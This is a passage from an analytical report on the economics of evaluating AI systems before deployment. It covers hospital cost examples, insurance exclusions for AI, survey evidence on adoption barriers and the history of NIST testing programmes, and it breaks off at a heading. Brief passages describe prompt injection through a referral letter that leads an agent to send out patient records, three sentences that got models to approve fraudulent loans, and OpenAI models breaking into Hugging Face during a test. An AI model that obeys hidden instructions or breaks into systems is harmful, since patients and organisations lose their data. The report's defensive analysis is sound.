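If the hospital is more optimistic and puts the odds at 70:30 in favour of the safer system, the average chance of failure is 3.7% and the expected loss is £1.85 million. The hospital would then deploy without a test, for an expected gain of £0.15 million. A perfect test would stop it from deploying in the 30% of cases where the system is the dangerous one. In each of those cases, the hospital would avoid an expected loss of £5 million and give up £2 million in benefits, so the test is worth 30% of £3 million, or £0.9 million.

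| How often the test is right | Yearly value at 50:50 odds (hospital declines without a test) | Yearly value at 70:30 odds (hospital deploys without a test) |
|---|---|---|
| Always | £0.75 million | £0.9 million |
| 80% of the time | £0.3 million | £0.51 million |
| 60% of the time | Nothing | £0.12 million |

Tests help the cautious hospital because it can go ahead if the system passes. They help the optimistic hospital because it will stop if the system fails, so better evaluation could reduce adoption among operators who are already confident.

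Tests are worth most to operators who are close to changing their minds. A hospital that is 99% sure it has the safer system should pay at most £30,000 a year even for a perfect test. Girish Nadkarni of Mount Sinai made a similar point about the stakes, telling Fathom that bringing in external auditors for every use of AI would be unworkable, but that for high-risk decisions it becomes almost standard.

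The example assumes the hospital cares only about averages. If a loss of £50 million would close the hospital, it should insist on a much lower chance of failure. The example also assumes the hospital bears the whole loss. Suppose instead that half of it falls on patients who are never compensated. At 50:50 odds, the hospital's own expected loss is £1.375 million, so it deploys, although the hospital and its patients together lose £0.75 million a year on average. A perfect test would be worth £0.25 million to the hospital but £1.5 million to the hospital and its patients together.

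Some operators may pay for a test that cannot change their decision. Brundage and colleagues argue that an independent audit helps an operator show, before anything goes wrong, that it took reasonable care. This is useful in court, but it also gives operators a reason to buy reports that are too weak for them to learn much from.

### When many operators face the same question

Suppose 40 hospitals are considering the same system, and each puts the odds at 50:50. A test that is right 80% of the time costs £3 million a year, because somebody has to repeat it whenever the model changes. The test is worth £0.3 million to each hospital, so, as with the dialysis test, none will buy it alone. But it is worth £12 million to all 40 together, four times its cost.

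This is the strongest argument for a shared test, but it depends on the 40 hospitals having the same question. If the testers use one hospital's records, and the result is right only 60% of the time for the other 39, it is worth nothing to them. The test's total value then falls from £12 million to £0.3 million, which is less than the £3 million it costs. Public funders should therefore ask how well a shared test's results carry over from one operator to another before they pay for it.

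### What a developer's report leaves out

The available test report usually comes from the developer, and its results often apply poorly to the operator's own system. For example, a hospital might be considering a model that, in the developer's tests, answered 92% of medical exam questions correctly and resisted 99% of attempts to make it reveal private data. The exam questions come with tidy summaries, but the hospital's system has to work from years of disordered notes. The testers may not have given the model a database or a way to send messages, and the hospital plans to give it both. They probably didn't test attacks through the hospital's referral forms, which a real attacker could fill in. The vendor may also have moved to a newer version of the model since the report came out.

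The hospital cannot turn the 99% into a yearly chance of a leak either, because it does not know how often or how skilfully real attackers will try.

Developers could report more, but they could not fill all of these gaps alone. Fathom notes that they mostly cannot see which workflows use their models or whom the results affect. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* therefore recommends different evaluations for developers and for the companies that use their models. Brundage and colleagues likewise want particular high-risk uses tested, alongside the audits they propose for developers.

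A developer's report is still useful for ruling models out. If the model fails tidy exam questions, the hospital has little reason to try it on untidy notes. Also, only the developer can properly test some things, such as whether thieves could copy the model's weights.

Even a report on exactly the right task would have to be very precise to settle the hospital's decision. If the system writes 100,000 letters a year and each has the same small chance of causing a disaster, a 1% yearly chance of disaster means one in about 10 million letters, and a 10% yearly chance means one in about 950,000. By the rule for rare failures, the hospital would need about 2.8 million letters without a disaster to rule out the 10% figure with 95% confidence. A test that is right 80% of the time would therefore have to use other evidence, such as near misses, weaknesses in the system's design and what happens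 when someone attacks it.

### What operators do without good tests

Operators often try a system on a small scale before they decide. A pilot shows whether staff like the system, how much time it saves, and which errors are common, but it provides very little evidence about rare disasters. In the example with 50:50 odds, three months at full scale without a serious failure would raise the hospital's confidence that it has the safer system from 50% to only 50.6%. The hospital would need more than seven years without a serious failure to justify deploying on that evidence alone, and by then the vendor would have replaced the model many times. The hospital can learn more from a pilot that logs near misses, as long as somebody investigates them.

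Pilot projects can also continue without leading to a decision. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* cites a report on aviation, insurance and finance that attributes this partly to insufficient standards.

In a staged rollout, the hospital starts with one ward and adds others as long as nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from wrong doses, because fewer patients receive the letters, but not the damage from a data leak if the system on that one ward can read the whole database. The main cost is delay. If the system is the safer one, running it at a tenth of full scale for a year gives up about £1.35 million.

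Human review is the most familiar safeguard. If a doctor spends two minutes on each of the 100,000 letters, at £60 an hour, the review costs £200,000 a year. To make deployment worthwhile at 50:50 odds, the review would have to prevent about 35% of the disasters that would otherwise happen. The hospital may not know whether its doctors would catch that many. Fathom warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever the machine suggests, and of alert fatigue, in which people see so many warnings that they stop noticing them. Both get worse as the number of AI-assisted decisions grows. The hospital can cheaply measure how many errors its doctors miss by slipping letters with known errors into the pile. However, reading letters will not prevent a data leak elsewhere in the system.

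The hospital can also restrict what the system is allowed to do. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an AI agent that can read private data, take in material from untrusted outsiders, and send information out. A system that reads patient records and referral letters and also sends messages has all three abilities, so an instruction hidden in a letter could make it send out the records. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends removing one of the three before looking for insurance. For instance, the hospital could let the system draft letters but have staff send them.

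Suppose restricting the system halves the yearly benefit to £1 million but cuts the cost of a serious failure to £10 million. The expected loss is £0.55 million a year, so the hospital gains an expected £0.45 million a year without any test. With this option available, a perfect test is worth only £0.3 million. The test that is right 80% of the time is worth nothing, because the hospital would choose the restricted system whatever the result.

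This is a serious objection to the argument for funding evaluation, since a cheap restriction can replace a mediocre test. But if the system is the safer one, the hospital gives up £0.6 million a year by restricting it and may never find out that it was safer. Restrictions also make less sense for a system whose purpose is to act on its own. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues more broadly for limiting the damage from failures, holding that companies that prepare for recurring AI accidents could eventually outperform those that are ahead at first.

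An operator could use a contract to shift the loss to the vendor, but most vendors refuse to take it. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports that other model developers offer comparable terms. A hospital that pays £300,000 a year on such terms could recover at most 0.6% of a £50 million loss. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google protect customers against some intellectual property claims, but this protection does not cover injuries or cyberattacks. Even large companies often accept these terms because they have so few developers to choose from.

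Garland suggests asking vendors whether they would underwrite the risk of a system they call safe. If a vendor agreed and had enough money to pay, the hospital would have better evidence than most test reports provide. A refusal is much less informative, because both careful and careless vendors refuse.

### How insurers treat AI risk

Insurance alone does not make a deployment worthwhile if the expected loss exceeds the benefit. An insurer that knows no more than the hospital in the example would have to charge at least the expected loss of £2.75 million, and the hospital would still decline. But if the insurer tests the system and finds that it is the safer one, it could charge £0.5 million plus its own costs, and the hospital could go ahead. An insurer with 40 such customers could also pay for a test that none of them would buy alone.

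Most insurers cannot yet do this. In a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which CSIS cites, insurers admitted that they collect little data on how their customers use AI and that their answers were mostly opinion. They also worry that many customers could have the same failure at once. If the system leaked the records of all 40 hospitals, the bill would be £2 billion. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that covers combined losses across many customers.

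Many insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes what each removes from a general liability policy:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury.
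- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy that covers products and completed work.

Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that Verisk defines generative AI broadly, as a trained system that can create "content or responses". If an AI-written letter gave a wrong dose and injured a patient, an insurer that had added the CG 40 47 exclusion to the policy could refuse the claim. The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further with an exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies. CSIS quotes its wording as covering "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so the insurer could invoke it even when someone only claims that AI was involved.

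It is unclear how many customers these exclusions affect. CSIS cites a report that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, but approval only gives an insurer the option. AIG, for example, has the option but told regulators it had no plans to use it. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the Verisk forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, says that Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents and that Marsh, the largest insurance broker, will advise clients to leave insurers that impose AI exclusions.

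CSIS argues that many American businesses effectively cannot do what they cannot insure, so AI exclusions in insurance policies will slow adoption. This is a forecast about future renewals, since CSIS also says that most current business policies are generally assumed to cover AI.

For now, the more common problem is "silent" cover, where a policy neither includes nor excludes AI. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is of this kind. An operator may then learn what its policy covers only after a loss. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, explains that a company attacked by an autonomous agent can probably claim on its cyber policy, but that the policy will not automatically pay if the company's own agent attacks someone else.

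Two comparisons of AI risks with insurance policies differ widely on how much is covered. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the combinations on which insurers had taken a public position, just over half were covered and about a fifth were excluded. CSIS reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of business policy and lists about 80% of the combinations as excluded.

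The figures probably differ mainly because Leung and colleagues included specialist AI products. They also counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, and they call their figure an upper bound. The other table understates coverage because it includes pairings that nobody would expect to be covered, such as a patent claim under an employment policy.

Some of the specialist insurance products depend on evaluation. Munich Re has offered one since 2018. It agrees on a target with the customer, such as a maximum error rate, and pays if the AI system misses it. The limit is $50 million, which would not fully cover the hospital's £50 million loss.

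The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) links insurance cover to a certificate called AIUC-1. LRQA, an assurance company that works with AIUC, says that certified companies undergo an audit of their policies and safeguards and thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. The voice company ElevenLabs was the first to get such a policy, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The policy covers what ElevenLabs' voice agents do when customers use them, which is closer to what an operator needs than a test of the underlying model. However, as with any red-teaming, withstanding 5,000 simulated attacks does not establish a failure rate.

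When AIUC launched, Fortune (2025) reported that the company wanted to build the insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. A company that earns money from all three could be tempted to certify too easily, although it would also lose money if the agents it certified and insured failed. Rajiv Dattani, one of AIUC's founders, also co-wrote the audit proposal by Brundage and colleagues.

The Geneva Association (2025) surveyed 600 people in six countries who decide on or influence their companies' insurance, and more than 90% saw a need for insurance against AI risks. The companies that use generative AI most, or have already had serious incidents, tended to be the most interested. This could lead to adverse selection, with safer customers dropping out as prices rise.

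The history of cyber insurance is a reason not to expect too much of insurers. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study, cited by CSIS, that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to make their customers more secure. Cyber insurance became a large business even though insurers could never properly check their customers' defences. An AI insurer that tests systems before covering them would know more than cyber insurers did, but a competitor could skip the tests and charge less.

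## Evidence on whether lack of assurance holds back adoption

A hospital can reasonably reject an AI system that nobody has tested well enough. It is harder to show that many organisations do this, or that better tests would change their decisions.

David Sully, who runs the British AI testing company Advai, writes in *From Pilot to Scale* (2025) that most organisations are stuck in "perpetual pilot mode" because they have not solved the problem of trust. He gives no figures, and his company sells the assurance he recommends. His only example of an operator is an unnamed technology chief in financial services, who wanted AI to review loan applications but had seen how easily such systems could be misled. Sully also describes an evaluation in which three well-worded sentences got leading models to approve fraudulent loans. A bank that has seen such a result already knows about a fault, and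 needs it repaired more than it needs another test.

### The reasons firms give

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and from November 2025 to February 2026 it added detailed questions about AI. About 117,000 businesses responded, roughly 10% of those asked (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). The Bureau asked firms with no plans to use AI in the next six months for their reasons. *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* (Smith) gives the answers for that state, which closely track the national results. About 63% of these firms said AI did not apply to their business. Privacy or security concerns and lack of knowledge tied for second at about 22% each, ahead of cost (7%) and a lack of skilled workers (6%).

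About 56% of North Carolina firms had no plans to use AI, and those that cited privacy or security concerns as a reason make up about 12% of all firms. Another 21% did not know whether they would use AI, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Only firms without plans were asked for their reasons, so the undecided firms apparently gave none, although better evidence might matter most to them.

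Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms with at least ten workers that have considered AI but do not use it why they decided against it. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an article from the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, gives the results for 2025. The most common reason was lack of expertise, cited by 70% of these firms, but more than half also cited unclear legal consequences and fear of breaching privacy rules. Only 18% said AI would not be useful.

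Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned a telephone survey of 3,500 private businesses with at least five employees from February to May 2025. Its report, *AI Adoption Research* (2026), found that 71% had not identified a use for AI and 60% lacked the skills. Far fewer mentioned unclear regulation or ethical concerns. A YouGov poll of smaller British businesses found almost the opposite order. Among firms not planning to use AI, 49% cited data privacy and security, and 30% saw no value in AI.

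| Survey | Firms that gave reasons | Most common reason | Reasons closest to distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, North Carolina results | No plans to use AI within six months | Not applicable (63%) | Privacy or security (22%) |
| Eurostat, 2025 | Considered AI but do not use it | Lack of expertise (70%) | Legal consequences (54%), privacy (53%) |
| DSIT, 2025 | All firms, including users | No identified use (71%) | Unclear regulation (28%), ethics (22%) |
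| YouGov | No plans to use AI | Privacy and security (49%) | The same, plus ethics (19%) |

The ranking of reasons for not adopting AI depends heavily on who answers. Euronews (2026) reports the reasons European firms give as shares of all businesses, and on that basis legal uncertainty drops to 7.5%. A writer could therefore cite a source for saying that legal uncertainty deters more than half of European firms, or about one in 13.

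The higher figure is more relevant to the argument about evaluation, because a better test might persuade a firm that has considered AI and held back, but it will not persuade one that has never thought about AI. Similarly, in the British survey, 43% of the firms that planned to adopt AI cited unclear regulation, compared with 28% of all firms. But 68% of the firms planning to adopt AI also cited limited skills, so unclear regulation was not their most common problem.

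DSIT also asked firms how significant each barrier was, and emphasises in its summary that ethical concerns ranked highest. This ranking covers only the firms that mentioned each barrier. Multiplying the share of firms that mentioned a barrier by the share of those firms that called it significant gives the share of all firms for which it is significant.

| Barrier | Firms that cite it | Of those, how many call it significant | Share of all firms |
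|---|---|---|---|
| No identified use | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Limited skills | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
| High cost | 23% | 76% | 17% |

Ethical concerns deter a small group strongly, but lack of need still deters more than twice as many firms.

### What a test could do about these reasons

None of these surveys seems to have included inadequate testing as an answer option. The closest options cover several problems, and evaluation could solve only some of them.

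If a hospital says in a survey that it does not use AI because of privacy, its answer does not show whether a security evaluation would help. The hospital may not know whether the law allows it to send patient records to a vendor's computers, which is a question for a lawyer. It may worry that the vendor will train a model on the records, which it can settle in the contract. Or it may fear that an attacker will trick the system into releasing the records, and a security evaluation would help with that. "Ethical concerns" is an even broader answer, because it can include the loss of jobs.

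The surveys could also understate distrust. A hospital manager who would never use AI for drug dosing might answer that AI is not applicable. A firm that says it lacks expertise may mean that nobody on its staff can judge whether a product is safe. Some of the firms DSIT interviewed said that limited knowledge made AI tools hard to evaluate or try out. A good independent report would be more useful to such a firm than to one with its own specialists, provided that someone there could understand it.

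DSIT followed its survey with 100 longer interviews, which bear more directly on trust. Many firms worried about data security and wrong answers, and those that did not use AI were more likely to express distrust. But most firms said their concerns had not stopped or delayed them. Asked what would help, firms mentioned clearer regulation and industry standards, training, funding, and examples of uses that others had already tried. Standards and proven examples are forms of assurance, so there is some demand for assurance even among firms that say their concerns did not hold them up.

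Firms in the survey that had adopted AI also had short delays. Of these firms, 71% had considered it for about a year beforehand, and only 3% for five years or more. These figures leave out firms that are still waiting, which are the ones Sully has in mind.

### Whether doubts go together with lower use

Surveys that ask firms why they haven't adopted AI rely on firms knowing their own motives. Economists can check the answers by testing whether AI is less common where more firms report a given concern.

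Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the Eurostat data for 24 industries in 15 EU countries to compare concerns about AI with the share of firms in each industry that used at least three kinds of it. They allowed for lasting differences between countries and between industries. They sorted eight obstacles into three groups. The first contains legal uncertainty, ethics and data protection. The second, which they call "mismatch", contains missing expertise, poor data, incompatible equipment and lack of usefulness. The third is cost.

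From 2021 to 2024, extensive use of AI was 0.16 standard deviations lower in industries where legal, ethical and privacy concerns were one standard deviation more common (a standard deviation measures the typical spread between industries). This is consistent with the trust argument. Mismatch had no clear effect in that period. In 2025, however, use was 0.27 standard deviations lower where mismatch was one standard deviation higher, and the estimate for legal, ethical and privacy concerns was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

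Cette and colleagues think that firms were at first held back by cost and by legal and ethical worries about a new technology, and later by a shortage of skills, data and compatible systems. If they are right, the trust argument describes an earlier stage of adoption better than the current one. Yet more firms reported legal and privacy concerns in 2025 than in 2021, and only lack of expertise was more common. Firms may have become more worried and adopted AI anyway, or the worry may have spread so evenly across industries that comparing them could no longer reveal its effect.

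The method also makes it hard to separate legal doubts from lack of expertise, because industries in which many firms cite the first tend to be those in which many have the second. When Cette and colleagues analysed all the years together, legal, ethical and privacy concerns had no clear effect once they included mismatch. Part of any negative link between reported obstacles and adoption may also be arithmetic. Only firms without AI can give a reason for not using it, so when more firms adopt AI, fewer are left to report an obstacle.

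Using AI can also affect firms' answers, because firms discover legal problems and missing skills by trying to use it. To reduce this problem, Cette and colleagues replaced each country's answers with the average from the other countries, and their main results held. This method works if firms' use of AI affects answers only in their own country, but it does not help if an event, such as a scandal in one industry, raises concern and reduces use across Europe at once.

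### Adoption is rising anyway

Weak evaluation has not stopped many organisations from adopting AI. Britain's Office for National Statistics reported in July 2026 that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI, up from about 12% in September 2023. In the same survey, 41% said that nothing had prevented or delayed their adoption of AI in the previous three months. Those that had difficulties mentioned expertise and cost most often, and regulation less often.

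American figures need more care because in November 2025 the Census Bureau switched from asking about AI use in producing goods or services to asking about its use in any business function. Growth across that date is therefore partly due to the wording. On the new question, about 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports a rise from 18% to 22% in eight months. The growth up to May came from firms with at least 20 employees, while use by smaller firms did not change significantly, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Larger firms have more lawyers and security staff who could object, but they also have more people who know how to use AI.

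If safety doubts often led firms to cancel AI projects late, fewer firms would adopt AI than had planned to. TechInformed describes a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares firms' forecasts with actual adoption. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026. Late cancellations therefore do not seem to be holding down the recent total. However, firms that distrusted AI from the start would not show up as a shortfall in this comparison, because they never planned to adopt it.

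Adoption might have been faster with assurance, so rising use does not show that assurance is unimportant. Adoption figures also combine very different uses. Bonney and colleagues found that American firms with AI mostly use it in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Writing or editing is the most common task for which workers use generative AI. A bad sentence in an advertisement does little harm, and the person who asked for it can see the mistake. A hospital that uses AI for its newsletter counts as an adopter even if it would never use the same model to write a discharge letter.

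In the British survey, conducted in early 2025, 32% of businesses expected significant barriers to using AI agents, which act on their own, compared with 18% for text generation. Only 7% of AI users had agents. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Large companies are thus expanding their use of riskier systems while evaluators still disagree about how to test them.

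Operators may also hesitate to adopt AI because they doubt its financial benefit, and even a safety evaluation that finds no problems may not persuade them. In McKinsey's survey, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. In Britain, 77% of the AI users in DSIT's survey had seen no change in revenue.

### What the public and employees do

Polls of the public, such as the one Partnership on AI cites, are weak evidence of what operators decide. People can also dislike AI and still use it heavily. ONS cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in which 43% of American workers reported using generative AI for their jobs in early 2026, a larger share than in Britain (about 36%) or the other European countries named.

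Many employees use AI without waiting for their organisation to decide whether to adopt it. ONS found that 55% of British employees used AI for work or education, though only 35% of businesses reported using it. Some of that difference arises because the employee figure includes education, and businesses may not count light use. In the United States, 22.6% of firms said their employees used AI in work tasks, compared with 17.9% that used it in a business function.

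Unofficial use complicates the idea that uncertainty delays deployment. A hospital might spend a year deciding whether to approve a system for discharge letters while its doctors paste patient notes into a public chatbot. DSIT's survey would record no deployment, even though the hospital would face much of the risk without any of the controls. DSIT acknowledges that its survey could not detect such use.

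### The sectors where mistakes cost most

The argument for evaluation mainly concerns hospitals, banks, utilities and public agencies, which the European surveys cover poorly. The ONS survey leaves out finance, energy supply, public administration, defence and publicly provided health care. DSIT's survey includes finance and energy but excludes health, education, public administration and defence. Cette and colleagues studied industries including electricity and water, but not banking, health care or government. Low figures for legal or security concerns in these sources are therefore weak evidence about health care or defence.

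Finance is the best covered of the high-stakes sectors, and it uses more AI than most. As of 3 May 2026, 33.9% of American finance and insurance firms used AI, compared with 19.8% of all firms, according to Digital Watch. In Britain, 21% of finance and real estate firms used AI in 2025, compared with an average of 16%. Among British firms that cited unclear regulation, however, those in finance and real estate were more likely than others to call it a significant barrier. Strict rules and expensive mistakes evidently do not keep AI out of the sector. But financial firms work mostly with text and data, which suits AI, and they might use it more if they trusted it. The surveys also do not distinguish a bank that drafts emails with AI from one that approves loans with it.

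More is known about how health care organisations check AI than about why they reject it. Mount Sinai's checks are well ahead of common practice, since few AI health tools have a plan for monitoring them once they are in use. Williams and Scurrell cite a 2025 survey across all sectors in which fewer than half of organisations monitored the AI systems they were using for accuracy, misuse and changes in performance over time. Among small firms, the share was 9%.

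Most other operators rely on people to check AI outputs. In DSIT's survey, 84% of AI users said someone gave at least some input to AI outputs or checked them, and 2% said nobody did. The 84% figure is less reassuring because the firms interviewed usually left checking to whoever had asked for the output, and only a few had a set procedure. One large industrial firm said its use of ChatGPT to save time needed no oversight.

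These firms adopted AI without measuring how often it fails. Better evaluation would first help them find out whether they should have adopted it, and some might then stop using it. Surveys of non-users cannot show this side of the trust gap, in which adopters may be too confident.

### Decisions that followed a test

A documented case of an operator adopting, restricting or dropping a system because of an evaluation would be more convincing than a survey answer. Public examples are hard to find. A hospital that rejects a product has little reason to announce it, and might annoy the vendor if it did. A hospital that buys one usually has several reasons, such as price, a good pilot and a recommendation from another hospital, and may not know which was decisive. Sully's example of a bank's technology chief comes close, but the chief is anonymous and Sully does not say what the bank finally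 did.

Test results may influence buyers, but too few cases are public to show how often a published evaluation changes a purchase. A public funder would most want to know that figure.

It is also too early to see how the incidents of 2026 have affected buyers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, but the British survey closed on 28 June, and the latest American figures run only into July. If adoption fell later in the year, the fall would be hard to attribute to the breach. The breach happened during a developer's own test, so a hospital that uses AI for discharge letters might not consider it relevant. Insurers were also already preparing to exclude AI from their policies, which could reduce adoption too.

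### How researchers could find the cause

Surveys show which reasons firms choose from a list for not adopting AI, but not whether the same firms would adopt it if they had better evidence about its safety and security. To measure that, researchers need to compare firms that received a credible evaluation with similar firms that did not.

One approach, which economists call difference-in-differences, compares the change in adoption after an evaluation is published with the change for unevaluated systems over the same period. Suppose 10% of hospitals use AI systems that write discharge letters and 10% use systems that read X-rays when a respected body publishes tests of the letter systems only. A year later, 18% use letter systems and 14% use X-ray systems. If use of letter systems would also have grown by 4 percentage points without the tests, the tests account for the other 4 points of growth.

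The comparison would be misleading if the body chose to test letter systems because hospitals were already keen to buy them, since their use would then have grown faster anyway. Researchers can check whether use of the two kinds of system grew at the same pace in earlier years. They should also look for other changes that coincided with the testing, such as a price cut or a new law.

Comparing whole sectors with and without good tests is easier but less reliable. Programming has many benchmarks, and AI use is high in the American information sector, which includes software companies. The rate there is 39.7%, twice the national average. But programmers can also check code by running it. AI may have spread in the sector because its mistakes are easy to catch, and the benchmarks may have contributed little.

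A finer comparison is between systems that narrowly pass and narrowly fail certification. If the pass mark is 80, a system that scores 81 is probably hardly better than one that scores 79. If hospitals buy far more of the first, the certificate is probably the reason. This comparison requires many systems close to the pass mark, and so far few certificates of any kind exist.

The most convincing design is a randomised trial. Researchers would recruit hospitals that are about to choose a system and are unlikely to share information about it with one another, give half of them an independent evaluation report, and compare adoption in the two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in adoption from 20% to 30%, they would need about 290 hospitals in each group. The trial would be large but feasible, and it would cost little compared with many of the evaluations it is meant to justify,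 because the researchers would only have to hand out a report and record decisions.

New laws may provide natural comparisons. Illinois will start to require audits of large frontier developers in 2028, and researchers could compare demand for those developers' models with demand for models from smaller developers that the law does not cover. They could not compare hospitals with and without the published audit summaries, because every hospital in the country will be able to read them at the same time. A federal programme to test models before agencies use them might also allow comparisons between agencies.

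In any study design, the total number of adopters is a poor measure of an evaluation's effect. Suppose that 40 of 100 hospitals would deploy a system without an evaluation. After seeing the evaluation results, ten of the other 60 adopt systems that passed, and ten of the 40 drop systems that failed. The total is still 40, so a study that counted only adopters would show no effect, even though the evaluation changed the decisions of 20 hospitals.

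## What earlier public testing programmes achieved

Nobody has yet measured how hospitals or banks respond to published evaluations of AI models. But governments have long paid for tests of other products, such as search software and cars, and researchers have studied what some of these programmes changed.

### A shared test for search engines

In the early 1990s, text search researchers had no good way to compare their systems. The largest test collection in common use held about 12,000 documents, far fewer than a real system might have to search, and researchers had no standard way to measure success. In 1991 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid Donna Harman of NIST to build a much larger collection. Harman persuaded DARPA to share it, and in 1992 NIST held the first Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) with about 750,000 documents.

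A TREC collection consists of documents, a list of things to search for, and judgments of which documents are relevant to each search. Every year, research groups tried their systems on the same collections, had their results judged, and met to discuss what worked and what failed. Groups that did not take part could use the collections too. Like the missing dialysis test, such a collection is a public good that few companies or universities would have paid for alone.

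NIST later paid the research institute RTI to find out whether the programme had been worth its cost. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) reported in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* that the programme cost its funders about $29 million from 1991 to 2009, or roughly $1.5 million a year. They estimated the benefits to American research groups at $105 million for the organisations that answered their survey and $153 million for the whole field. Discounted at 7% a year, the return was between $3.35 and $5.07 for each dollar spent.

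These figures depend on what researchers said TREC was worth to them. The survey offered each respondent a sum, asked whether TREC had contributed at least that much, and then raised or lowered the sum depending on the answer. The opening sum came from a formula:

(M + N × V × P) × X

M is the annual fee for joining a comparable data-sharing organisation ($200,000 for a company), N is the number of search researchers the respondent can speak for, V is the yearly cost of one researcher (about $146,000), P is a percentage that starts at 50%, and X is the number of years the respondent's organisation has used TREC. The survey's first question to a company with ten researchers and ten years of use would therefore be whether TREC had been worth at least $9.3 million. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that the opening sum in such a game can influence the final answer.

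The sample was probably also biased in TREC's favour. Only 93 respondents worked for American organisations, and 83% of them had attended TREC workshops. The researchers had recruited partly through TREC's mailing list. The calculation also assumes that nobody else would have started a similar programme, although Rowe and colleagues thought another government agency might eventually have done so. Still, on the lower estimate, respondents could have overstated TREC's value threefold and the programme would have broken even.

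The dollar figures leave out the benefits to people who use search engines. Respondents thought TREC was responsible for about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009, which would have saved Americans up to 3.15 billion hours. Rowe and colleagues kept this estimate out of their total because it is so uncertain.

A formula from a TREC paper became the basis of Inktomi, an early web search engine. NIST's slides on the programme quote IBM as saying that insights from taking part had helped to improve its products. TREC also trained people. Of the 61 academics in the survey, 84% thought that taking part as a student improved a graduate's job prospects, and one web search company valued such recruits for their practical experience. AI evaluation would benefit from a programme that trains people in the same way.

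Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, credited TREC with reviving research on search. But he told Rowe and colleagues that it had mattered less for web search since the early 2000s, because web companies were by then working with much larger collections than TREC's.

### Repeated tests of face recognition

In NIST's face recognition tests, developers send NIST their finished software, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs the developers never see. Outside evaluators of AI models, by contrast, usually send their questions to the developer's computers. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reports results for 127 algorithms, nearly all from commercial developers. The main set of images contained 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people.

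NIST also repeated its 2013 test exactly, so the results from the two years can be compared directly. In each search, the software had to match a photograph of a person to a different photograph of them in a database of 1.6 million people.

| What NIST counted as a miss | Best algorithm, October 2013 | Best algorithm, June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The right person was not first on the list | 4.1% | 0.23% |
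| The right person was not among the first 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| The right person did not score above a strict threshold | 9.7% | 1.6% |

The strict threshold allows one false alarm per 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database. By that measure, the best software improved sixfold in five years, compared with almost eighteenfold by the measure in the first row.

Grother and colleagues attribute the improvement to neural networks, which replaced older methods across the industry. NIST had also tested face recognition in 2010, yet between 2010 and 2013 the leading developer cut its misses by only about 30%, and its active competitors cut theirs by about 10%. The tests were much the same in both periods, so they cannot explain why progress was so much faster in the second. They may have helped in smaller ways, such as by giving developers technical feedback after each round. Researchers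 developing the new methods also used other, public benchmarks.

The tests showed buyers which suppliers had caught up. By 2018 at least 28 developers had software that was more accurate than the best of 2013, but on some tasks developers' error rates ranged from a few tenths of one percent to more than 50%. NIST (2018) ranked the developers by name in its published tables and advised users to update their technology. Neither publication examines how many users did so, so the tests are better evidence that a public body can measure a fast-moving technology than that its measurements change what people buy.

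Buyers also could not rely on the headline figure alone. NIST announced that 0.2% of searches had failed, compared with 4% in 2014. But in a database of 12 million people, with the strict threshold, even the most accurate algorithms missed between 10% and 20%. The higher figure is the relevant one for an agency looking for people who apply for a second driving licence under a false name, because it has too few staff to check every false alarm and so needs the strict threshold. The algorithms were also prototypes, and some companies that sell face recognition did not take part.

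### Ratings for cars and certificates for encryption

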